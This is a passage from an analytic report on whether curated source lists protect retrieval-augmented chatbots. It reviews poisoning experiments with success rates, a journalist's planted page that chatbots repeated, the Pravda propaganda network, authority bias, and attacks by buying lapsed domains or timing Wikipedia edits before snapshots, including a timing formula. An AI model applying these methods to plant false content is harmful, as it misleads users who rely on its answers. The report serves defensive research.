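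Large collections gave little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank the few best genuine ones. But the test also favored the attacker. The system passed five texts to the model, and in the smallest collection about 96% of these were planted, so the model had almost nothing true to compare them with. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes further and says that such attacks work only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the results. One bad site on a source list will rarely supply that many texts unless it publishes a lot about the same question.

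*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) repeated the test with one planted text among the five retrieved, using only questions that the system had answered correctly beforehand. The *PoisonedRAG* method still produced the wrong answer 54.7% of the time on four cheaper models and 42.8% on four stronger ones. *DenialRAG* also tested texts that cited invented experts or institutions, and texts that presented the false answer as a recent update. The table gives the results for the stronger models, averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

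| Model | Plain false claim | With invented authorities | Presented as an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 was somewhat more resistant to invented authorities than the older GPT-4o, but far more vulnerable to supposed updates. This weakness is hard to remove because one of the main reasons to use retrieval is to supply facts newer than the training data.

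These rates may be somewhat too high because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned the false claim only to reject it. Zou and colleagues used the same rule but checked some results by hand, which lowered GPT-4's figure on one collection from 97% to 92%.

### More realistic systems

Real systems usually split documents into short passages (chunking) and then rerank them. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps and tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. *Confundo* (2026) also found that published attacks are much weaker when a system processes documents in the ordinary way.

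When Nie and colleagues then adapted their planted texts to chunking and reranking, the texts succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. The researchers assumed a capable attacker with access to a reranker similar to the target's. The models were the same in both tests, so the earlier drop must have come mostly from retrieval rather than from the models being harder to mislead. *Confundo* warns that developers who test their systems with the older attacks may wrongly conclude that the systems are safe.

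The low figures are probably the wrong ones to rely on for a retaken journal site. Rerankers score passages higher when they make sense by themselves and answer the question directly, as passages in an ordinary, clearly written article often do. The site's old links would also help its pages in a web search, which none of these experiments included.

### When the model cannot check from memory

The questions in those tests had well-known answers, so a model could compare a planted text with what it had learned in training. Shah and Ozgur (2026) removed that safeguard in *Synthetic Web* by generating four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, writing questions about them, and discarding any that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching. Each model answered each of 587 questions ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first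 search's results.

A single false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, a loss of almost three quarters of its correct answers. OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. True articles were still available, and the models could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits, but GPT-5 barely searched more (6.6 tool calls per question, up from 6.5). The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

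People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the four worlds, so this result mainly shows that the questions were answerable. The experiment also always put the false article first, which makes P(retrieved) close to 1, and gave the models only a basic prompt. GPT-5 was the strongest model tested, and later models may do better. Still, findings in a specialist journal are more like facts about a fictional world than like the number of episodes in a television series, because the model may never have seen them and few other pages will report them.

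A genuine but outdated document can override a model's correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 such documents on questions it could nearly always answer without them. In medicine, the old document replaced the right answer in 74 of 83 cases. The rate was much lower in law (12 of 46), programming (2 of 18) and public policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are tiny. An old medical guideline on an approved site could therefore do as much damage as a planted text.

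*SafeSearch* (2025) found that an AI agent was more inclined to accept risky medical treatments when it searched the live web with Google than when it answered without searching. A manual review traced this largely to unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

### Thomas Germain's hot dogs

In 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested whether one page on a personal website could change what chatbots tell other people. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes publishing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which reported the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. The site had little traffic, but within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim.

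Germain's demonstration shows that one bad source can change an answer, and how quickly, but not how often this happens. The subject was also unusually easy. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, so there was little competing material. Futurism adds that the models' training data did not cover it, so they depended on search. Both probabilities in the product were therefore close to 1. A personal page claiming that a different team had won Euro 2024 would have had to compete with thousands of pages that said otherwise, and with what the model had learned in training.

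Germain's page had neither a famous name nor fifteen years of links from universities. When nobody else has written about a subject, a bad source can change the answer even without residual trust.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The same issue is behind a disagreement about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers; one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* argues that the network's material may be meant to be read by machines, a tactic the article calls "LLM grooming".

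NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated false claims from a Moscow-based news network in a third of responses (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of only 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
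|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions, each put eight times |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Responses that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Responses that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

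The two studies' results are much closer on links than on repeated claims, so most of the gap probably comes from the questions and the scoring. Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts asked about a claim neutrally. Another third were worded as if the claim were true, and the rest were designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. That fairly tests whether a propagandist could misuse a chatbot, but it overstates how much misinformation someone with an honest question would see. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

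NewsGuard's figures don't show that the network caused the errors, either. About 151 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 responses linked to the network, and some of those were debunking the claim, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. This is partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources, but the claims had also appeared elsewhere, since the network mostly copies its material. Alyukov and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links.

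Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. Three of their questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 responses to those questions linked to the network. All 34 links appeared in responses to narrower questions, for example about 13 supposed biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If the network had influenced chatbots broadly, links to it should also have appeared in the responses about widely debunked claims.

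This is good evidence against broad influence, although it rests on three questions repeated many times, and weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. As Lawfare notes, a story can spread through fringe sites until it fills a gap in reliable coverage, so both explanations can be true. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that this one does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that republishes everything will fill some gaps without aiming at them, and the wrong answers that result are as bad for users as planned ones.

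A data void, where few pages cover a topic, raises both probabilities in the product. A bad page is more likely to reach the model, and the model has fewer other pages to weigh against it. The real retailer's closure probably helped the cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers in the same way.

Later audits have not settled the argument. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot correctly rejected two false claims that NewsGuard had tested. The Decoder reports on a later NewsGuard audit in which six of ten chatbots repeated the network's invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. It also says that Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 and used the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead. Alyukov and colleagues were still getting links to the sites from Copilot in late April,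 so any block must have been incomplete. Either way, blocking a list of domains did not keep out the same text at another address.

A chatbot's results can also get worse over time. According to NewsGuard, Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 responses about the Pravda network's claims in May 2025, and did worse on Russian claims when retested in 2026. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false news claims, which were not limited to the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

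The most useful later comparison is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), because it includes ordinary search engines. NPR counted a chatbot as failing when it did not challenge a false story at all, and a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page of results offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, so they can evidently reject some of the bad material that a search returns. This is consistent with P(relied on) being well below 1 for stories that reliable outlets have covered.

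Curated lists have not entirely kept out the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited the network's sites, so an allowlist built from Wikipedia's references could include those sites.

### Does a respected name make a claim more believable?

Several experiments suggest that models give extra weight to a claim when a seemingly authoritative source supports it. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models mathematical, legal and medical problems, along with an endorsement of an answer from a supposed endorser with one of four levels of expertise. The more expert the endorser, the more often a wrong endorsement misled the models, and the more confident they became in their wrong answers.

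In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) tested something closer to retrieval by taking questions that eight models had answered correctly and adding a note saying that a verified source supported a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the correct answers, and the effect grew as the note sounded more authoritative. The models were much less willing to accept the same kind of wrong answer from a user. Developers have trained models not to simply agree with users, but that training evidently does not carry over to sources.

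Kumar also searched the internal activity of some of the models for patterns associated with following a source. In three families of open models, removing this pattern reduced compliance with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the pattern for agreeing with users had a far smaller effect. This suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate, so a model that passes a test for agreeing too readily with users may still fail one for deferring to sources.

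*DenialRAG* reports more mixed results. Invented authorities made false texts more persuasive to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but not to GPT-5.5. These results may differ from Kumar's because of where the authority appears. In *DenialRAG*, the planted text itself cited the experts, and a model has reason to discount a document's claims about its own reliability. Kumar's note presented the source as already verified, which would be much harder for a model to discount.

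None of these experiments compared the same false article under a respected journal's name and under an unknown one, which would be the direct test for a hijacked site. The respected name would probably make the model rely on the article more, since the model has no sign that the site's owner has changed. In the peat example, if the journal's name raised the model's reliance on the article from 50% to 75%, the share of spoiled answers would rise from 20% to 30%. The site's old links may also have raised the chance that the article is retrieved in the first place.

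A journal's name is usually good evidence about what it publishes, so ignoring names altogether would be a poor response. The larger risk may come from developers who tell the model that everything on their allowlist is verified. That instruction is much like Kumar's note, and it would also apply to a listed site that someone else had taken over.

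## Is a curated collection safer than the open web?

A curated collection usually holds fewer bad documents than the open web, but it isn't always harder to tamper with. If the collection is a list of links, a stranger can change the content behind them without touching the list. If it is a saved snapshot, it can include a malicious edit timed to be captured. A small collection also leaves many questions unanswered, so a developer who chooses one trades coverage for better sources.

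### Buying up a dataset's links

The founding research on this kind of tampering concerned training data rather than retrieval. Carlini and colleagues examined ten lists of image links that AI developers use to train models. If a domain on one of these lists had lapsed, anyone who registered it could serve a different image under the old caption or name. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the list's maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

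A 2022 check of every domain on the ten lists found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of each list's images had been on domains that no longer existed. The oldest list, a set of public figures' faces from 2010, had the highest share. Many of these domains were cheap. About $60 a year would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its roughly 408 million images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of the same list, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller set of faces.

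Even a new list had this problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, someone with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues also bought six lapsed domains from each list, returned only error messages and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered. To test the effect of altered images, they trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, for each of ten target images. The model misidentified six of the ten targets in the way they had chosen.

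They found no evidence that anyone had done this in practice. They had the original images for one list, where only one domain had both a new holder and new images, and it served adverts. But they searched only two lists, both of images. Domains taken over by new holders have since turned up in retrieval. ChatGPT, for example, cited casino pages on an arts charity's old site.

### Editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it

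Editors often revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but any copy made in the meantime still contains it. Many AI datasets use Wikipedia's official copies instead of its live pages. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this weakness "frontrunning".

When they studied it, copying of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular one:

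expected time = start of this copy + (time it reached the article last time − start of the last copy)

If the software reached an article on peat bogs 9 hours and 40 minutes into the last copy, it would probably reach it at about the same point in the next. After allowing for errors in both the old time and the prediction, the researchers estimated that an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour on average. About 32% of the reversions they examined took longer than an hour, which means many bad edits would have stayed up long enough to be copied.

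They estimated from these timings that someone could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a single copy. This is well below 32% because an edit also fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, and they made cautious assumptions about this timing. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied.

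The researchers made no edits and calculated the 6.5% entirely from old editing records. Nobody could realistically vandalise that much of Wikipedia at once, since the site limits rapid editing and blocks vandals. The figure is better read as the chance that one attempt on a typical article succeeds. Someone targeting a single article could try several times, which would raise their chance of success.

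### Which of these attacks work on retrieval?

Buying a lapsed domain works at least as well against a system that fetches live pages. Someone who buys a journal's domain can write the whole article, whereas the buyer of an image domain could not change even the caption. The new text can also reach users the next time they ask a question, without a model being trained on it first.

The percentages from training don't apply to retrieval. The researchers needed a certain number of altered images to affect training, but a single page can be enough to affect retrieval. On a list of 1,000 journals, 0.01% would be a tenth of one journal. Retrieval is also easier to repair, because removing a bad page stops new answers from using it, whereas removing a bad image doesn't change a model already trained on it.

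Timing an edit is of little use against a system that fetches live pages, since the vandalism matters only if someone asks about the subject before an editor reverts it. Timing is far more useful against a system that answers from a stored copy. If the operator makes a copy on the 1st and replaces it on the 20th, an edit that lasts 30 minutes on the live page could last 19 days in the copy, about 900 times as long. A reader who checks the live article during that time will find nothing wrong once the edit has been reverted.

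| Collection | Who can change what the system reads | When they can do it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer list | Whoever controls a listed address or can post there | At any time after listing | Until the page changes again or the keeper drops the entry |
| Snapshot of pages that anyone can edit | Any member of the public | Shortly before the copy | Until the operator loads a clean copy |
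| Snapshot of a closed archive | The archive's own editors | Before the copy | Until the editors correct it and the operator copies it again |
| Web crawl | Anyone whose page the crawler visits | Before the visit | Until a later crawl replaces the page |

A pointer list can offer the same protection as a snapshot if its curator records a hash of each page (a short code computed from the content) and the system rejects any page that no longer matches. But this would also reject legitimate changes, and web pages change often.

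### What Iceland's archive could and couldn't answer

The University of Iceland's archive is a closed collection, so outsiders have little opportunity to tamper with it. Einarsson and colleagues measured what the university's service would lose by relying on the archive. The service had been largely dormant since 2013 and was about to reopen as Iceland prepared for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union.

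A Gemini model wrote 287 questions based on material from the referendum debate, and the system answered each one twice, once from the archive and once by searching the web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, some by more than one reviewer, for a total of 551 evaluations. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

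| Share of evaluations that passed | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | | |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The archive did badly on the first criterion because it lacked the material. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a notice that the articles did not contain enough information. Among the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, web search alone addressed 82 and the archive alone addressed eight.

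The last two columns leave out every answer that did not address its question. Among the remaining answers, the archive scored higher than web search on language, publishability and the relevance of its sources (78% against 65% for relevance). The difference in factual accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison may also overstate the archive's advantage, because the archive answered a different set of questions from web search, and they may have been easier.

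The archive's caution is worth the lost coverage only if wrong answers do enough harm. Suppose a user loses nothing when the system admits that it has no answer. At the rates in the table, about 78 of 100 web answers would address the question accurately and 14 would address it inaccurately, compared with about 43 and five for the archive. Web search therefore adds about 35 accurate answers and eight inaccurate ones (after rounding), so the archive is the better choice only if one inaccurate answer does more harm than about four accurate ones do good. If both methods are really 85% accurate when they answer, that threshold rises to nearly six. A wrong answer about drug doses might do that much harm, but this seems less likely for general questions about European fisheries policy, where a user who gets no answer will probably search the web anyway.

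### How to read the source flags

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined (35%) and in 16 of the 262 archive answers (6%). The study can't show that the archive's sources were more trustworthy, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag an archive article only as outdated. They had no way to report a badly biased archive article. The experiment treated the archive as trustworthy because editors had already approved its articles.

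Reviewers raised 110 flags against web sources, 87 of them for untrustworthiness, and these covered about 10% of all the citations they saw. In the 77 comments they left, the most common complaints were that a source was partisan (17), that it was an opinion piece (16) and that the answer should have cited a primary source instead (15). These complaints are about weak sources, not retaken domains or impostors, so a curated list would probably help more here by excluding opinion columns than by stopping attackers.

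The flags are also individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, which is too few to show how far they agreed. Reviewers could see whether an answer came from the archive or the web. Einarsson and colleagues also acknowledge that people with expertise in European affairs might seem to lean towards the EU. The study covered one service in one small language during one campaign, so the 35% may not hold elsewhere.

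Weak sources were hard to detect from the answers alone. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and the differences in language and invented facts were too small to be sure of. Reviewers considered the answers with a flagged source less publishable (47% against 81%), but they had looked at the sources, which many readers won't do.

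### A trusted list that the model mostly ignored

The web-search version already had a curated list in its prompt, which named dozens of trusted domains and told the model to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Einarsson and colleagues tested how much the list mattered by running all 287 questions through the same model and search tool twice more, once with that part of the prompt and once without it.

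With the list, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed domains, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. The list had some effect, but about four in five citations still went to other domains. Nobody reviewed the sources, and an unlisted source isn't necessarily a bad one, so the test shows only how closely the model followed the list.

In the 287 web answers from the main experiment, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Yet in the prompt test, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The cited outlets' audiences also leaned to the right of the population in the main experiment but matched its political balance in the prompt test.

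The runs differed in only two ways. The prompt test required citations in a fixed format, and it was run a few days apart from the main test. Einarsson and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. Either way, an audit of one set-up may reveal little about another that uses the same model and nearly the same prompt.

The trusted list includes an Irish fishing publication and all of doi.org, but not RÚV's domain. If the developers had made the list a hard filter, they would have excluded Iceland's main news source from every answer.

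### Does a narrower collection make answers more accurate?

The most direct test of a hard filter comes from neurology. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) put 130 questions to three versions of Perplexity's search model. They asked each question four times with the whole web available, then four times with search restricted to the two domains of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists marked the answers without knowing which were which.

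| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model, Sonar, gained most from the filter. Its answers had half the odds of a better mark when they cited at least one non-professional page, such as a blog or news story. The strongest model's marks had no clear link to its sources, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor pages. In the two stronger models, the filter mostly turned incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers into correct ones, and the share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed.

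Most developers should probably expect smaller gains than these. The researchers wrote the questions from the Academy's own guidelines, so the filter sent the models to the sites that published the answers. The researchers suggest a fairer test, keeping the American questions but restricting the search to European guidelines.

Other results from the same set of questions suggest that a close match matters more than curation in general. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that indexes only peer-reviewed research, got 82% right, about the same as the two stronger Perplexity models with access to the whole web. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, which is certified in Europe as a medical device and answers from a large curated database, got 76% right, close to the basic Sonar model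 with the two-domain filter. Prof. Valmed also refused three questions about diagnosing brain death, which may be a deliberate safeguard. All these tests date from the first half of 2025, and the models used are now old.

DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had GPT-4o answer 20 questions about long COVID using six set-ups. The sources included one clinical guideline, that guideline plus three systematic reviews, the 110 papers the guideline cites, and the PubMed database. A separate run of GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs. The guideline plus the three reviews did best overall, winning 57.5% to 65% of its comparisons.

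A 60% win rate on 20 questions is 12 wins, and 20 coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. The clinical example is more persuasive than the scores. Using PubMed, the model recommended exercise training because a review had carried the idea over from other diseases, although specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make long COVID worse. The four-document version said that any activity should be carefully tailored to the patient. The study compared open web search only on relevance and comprehensiveness, so it provides little evidence about the web as a whole.

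### Too many documents, or too few

Extra documents can lower accuracy even when nobody has planted anything, because they compete to be among the few passages the model is given. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) kept 143 questions fixed and enlarged the pool of candidate passages from ten to a full collection. As the pool grew, the software found the passage containing the answer less and less often. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) added filtered web pages to a collection of about 100,000 documents, making it roughly ten times larger. One model's accuracy with an embedding-based search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. But word matching got better at finding the right documents, probably because a larger collection makes it easier to estimate which words are rare.

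Web search can make a model's answers worse. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) reports that GPT models with a web search tool scored well below the same models without retrieval on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The paper suggests noisy search results as a likely cause but does not test this separately.

A collection can also be too narrow. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes CompactDS, a stored collection of 639 million documents. It combines a version of Common Crawl, cut by software from 894 billion words to 172 billion, with books, research papers, Wikipedia, mathematics pages and forum posts. The table shows how a small Llama model scored on five sets of exam questions.

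| What the model could search | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% |
| PubMed only | 48.4% |
| Wikipedia only | 49.4% |
| Google Search | 51.3% |
| Mathematics pages only | 51.6% |
| All of CompactDS, same settings as the single sources | 52.2% |
| All of CompactDS, with more passages and a second ranking step | 55.1% |

PubMed and Wikipedia are both respected sources, but neither helped much alone, because the exams ranged from physics to law. The broad collection did better than Google, although the comparison was not quite even. The researchers removed overlapping paragraphs to stop the model from finding the exam questions, and they applied a stricter rule to Google's results than to their own collection. Many of Google's pages also failed to load. With a larger model, QwQ 32B, the collection and Google performed about equally well.

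CompactDS falls between a curated list and the open web. Nobody approved its pages individually, but software removed most of the poor ones, and outsiders can't change the stored copies. These tests measured exam scores, not resistance to attack. A well-written false page would probably pass a filter that looks for educational text.

### Two studies of medical tools, two winners

The largest comparisons of specialised and general tools disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American doctors to compare answers from OpenEvidence with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, without telling them which system wrote which answer. The 620 main questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points for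 accuracy and by 39 points for source quality, its largest margin.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from another source. The result for source quality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors in the main analysis saw each answer without its citations and must have judged the sources from what the text mentioned. A second group saw the citations and reached similar verdicts.

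In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 test items to two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to three general models. The general models did better. *Nature Medicine* later published a version with newer models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that one reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions. JMIR reports that many experts were unsurprised by the result, because large general models often beat smaller specialised ones.

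The two studies used different questions and scoring methods, so both results could be right. Neither can establish whether curation helps, because each compared whole products. OpenEvidence differs from GPT-5.5 in its collection, model, instructions and intended style of answer. To isolate the effect of the collection, researchers would have to keep everything else the same, as Masanneck and colleagues did.

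### Who decides what goes on the list?

The case for restricting sources is strongest when a recognised body has already settled what counts as good evidence. A neurologist who wants the Academy's advice loses little when a system excludes blogs, and a two-domain filter takes almost no effort to set up. Restricting sources also keeps out cloned shops and other lookalike sites. Public services have a further reason to do it, because people may take their answers as official statements.

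Einarsson and colleagues are nevertheless wary of approved lists. A list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, and people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy. In Iceland, the list came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project, and the service that used it received money from the foreign ministry of the government that had called the referendum. The service is editorially independent, and nothing suggests that anyone abused the list. But a hard filter based on it would have determined which news outlets could inform answers to voters' questions, and few voters would have known it existed.

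Lists also tend to penalise sources that their curators have never considered. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that looks up each website in a published set of trust scores and gives any site it can't find a score of 0.0. A small journal such as the *Review of Upland Hydrology* would probably get the same score as a newly invented site. Small journals, local newspapers and publications in minor languages are the most likely to be missing, even where they are the best sources on a subject.

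One reply is that searching the open web also involves editorial power. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with two ordinary ones on 55,936 questions. The AI engines gave an average of 4.3 web addresses per answer, while the ordinary ones gave ten, and 37% of the domains the AI engines used did not appear in the ordinary results. Their sources were about as risky as the ordinary ones. A company's software had therefore already narrowed the selection without making it noticeably safer. Einarsson and colleagues printed the Icelandic list in full, so anyone can see that RÚV is missing from it, but it is much harder to find out why web search left RÚV out of 287 answers.

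This reply works only for lists that people can read and challenge. A secret allowlist has the same fault as a secret ranking, and it may do more damage because a source it excludes can never appear.

Another reply is to let users choose the sources, as they already can with the sites for ChatGPT's deep research. A public service could offer a choice between its own archive and the wider web. Einarsson and colleagues also suggest showing readers where each source comes from, or having an independent body label sources without the power to block them. These options spread control over sources more widely, but they depend more on the judgment of readers, who have never been very good at judging websites. Nobody has yet tested whether such labels or choices would change what users of the Icelandic service believe.

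The objection to restricting sources carries more weight for a referendum than for a neurology clinic. Voters disagree about which outlets are fair, so a public service that restricts its sources should at least publish the list, explain its choices and give excluded outlets a way to object. In Iceland, the service could also try its own archive first and search the web only when the archive has no answer. Einarsson and colleagues similarly recommend adding the archive to the sources that web search can use. Their reviewers noticed several web answers that cited a weaker page when the archive had a better one.

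## How can the keeper of a list detect that an entry has changed?

The keeper of a list can detect a change only by comparing an entry with an earlier record of it, and a plain list of domains contains no such record. The keeper therefore saves evidence about the domain, its owner and its content on the day of listing, then checks the entry against that evidence on a schedule. If something important has changed, the keeper suspends the entry and restores it only after a person has investigated the change.

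Without repeated checks, stale entries build up. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured this in systems that link other things to domain names. Maven Central, a public library of Java software, lets publishers claim a name by proving once that they control the matching domain. A curated list whose keeper never rechecks its entries has the same design. By March 2026, 15% of Maven Central's 31,853 claimed names depended on a domain registration that had since ended. The figure was 24% for an older method of linking domains to cryptocurrency wallets, which also checks only once, and 2.7% for new websites' certificates, which expire. A newer wallet method checks the domain on every use, so it cannot have stale links. Differences between the systems' users may explain some of the gap. A stale link also isn't always dangerous, because nobody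 may have registered the domain again.

### What to save on the day of listing

For the *Review of Upland Hydrology*, the keeper would save:

- the domain's creation and expiry dates, from the public registration record;
- evidence of who runs the journal;
- the final address that a visitor reaches after any redirects;
- a copy of the home page and a few articles, with a fingerprint of each (a short code or set of numbers computed from the content).

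Evidence of ownership is the hardest to get, because domain registration records rarely name the holder. The keeper has to look elsewhere, such as the ISSN register, a university page that links to the journal, or a reply from the editor. The keeper should have at least one contact outside the journal's domain. If the only contact is editor@uplandreview.example and the domain lapses, a stranger who registers the domain will receive any email asking whether the society still runs the journal, and can answer yes.

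### What each check catches

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration status | A domain that is about to lapse | A sale, or a country domain with no redemption period |
| Creation date | A lapsed domain that someone has registered again | A name auctioned before deletion, a hacked site, an abandoned subdomain |
| Confirmation from the owner | A sale, a merger or a closure | An owner who lies or hasn't noticed a break-in |
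| Final address | A listed address that now forwards elsewhere | New content at the same address, or a redirect that only human visitors get |
| Exact hash | Any change to a fixed file | A file that was bad from the start |
| Similarity of subject | A casino site, or a law journal that starts printing papers from every field | A false article on the journal's usual subject |

Repeat checks detect change, so a lookalike address that the keeper copied by mistake could pass them for years. Checking the domain's creation date when adding the entry can help catch this mistake. For example, a four-month-old domain needs an explanation if the journal has fifteen years of back issues.

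A new creation date is probably the most useful sign that a domain has changed hands, and EchoLoc found 1.5 million re-registrations by comparing creation dates. This doesn't work everywhere, because Germany's registry omits creation dates from its query responses and Estonia's has no server for these queries. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues filled some gaps with daily DNS data. If a generic domain disappears from the DNS for 80 days or more, its old registration has almost certainly ended, because the whole expiry process takes about that long. A keeper could use the same rule, but only by checking the DNS often enough to notice the absence.

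The similarity check needs a threshold. Suppose the keeper stores (2, 3, 6) as the embedding of the journal's recent articles, and the software later fetches these pages:

- an honest new issue, (3, 2, 6), with a similarity of 48/49 ≈ 0.98;
- a casino page, (6, −3, 2), with a similarity of 15/49 ≈ 0.31;
- an old article with one result changed, with a similarity of about 1.

Any threshold between 0.31 and 0.98 would suspend the casino but pass both the genuine issue and the forgery, which scores highest. Counting new papers can help detect clones that stay roughly on subject, since a sudden surge like the one at the *Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology* is easy to spot.

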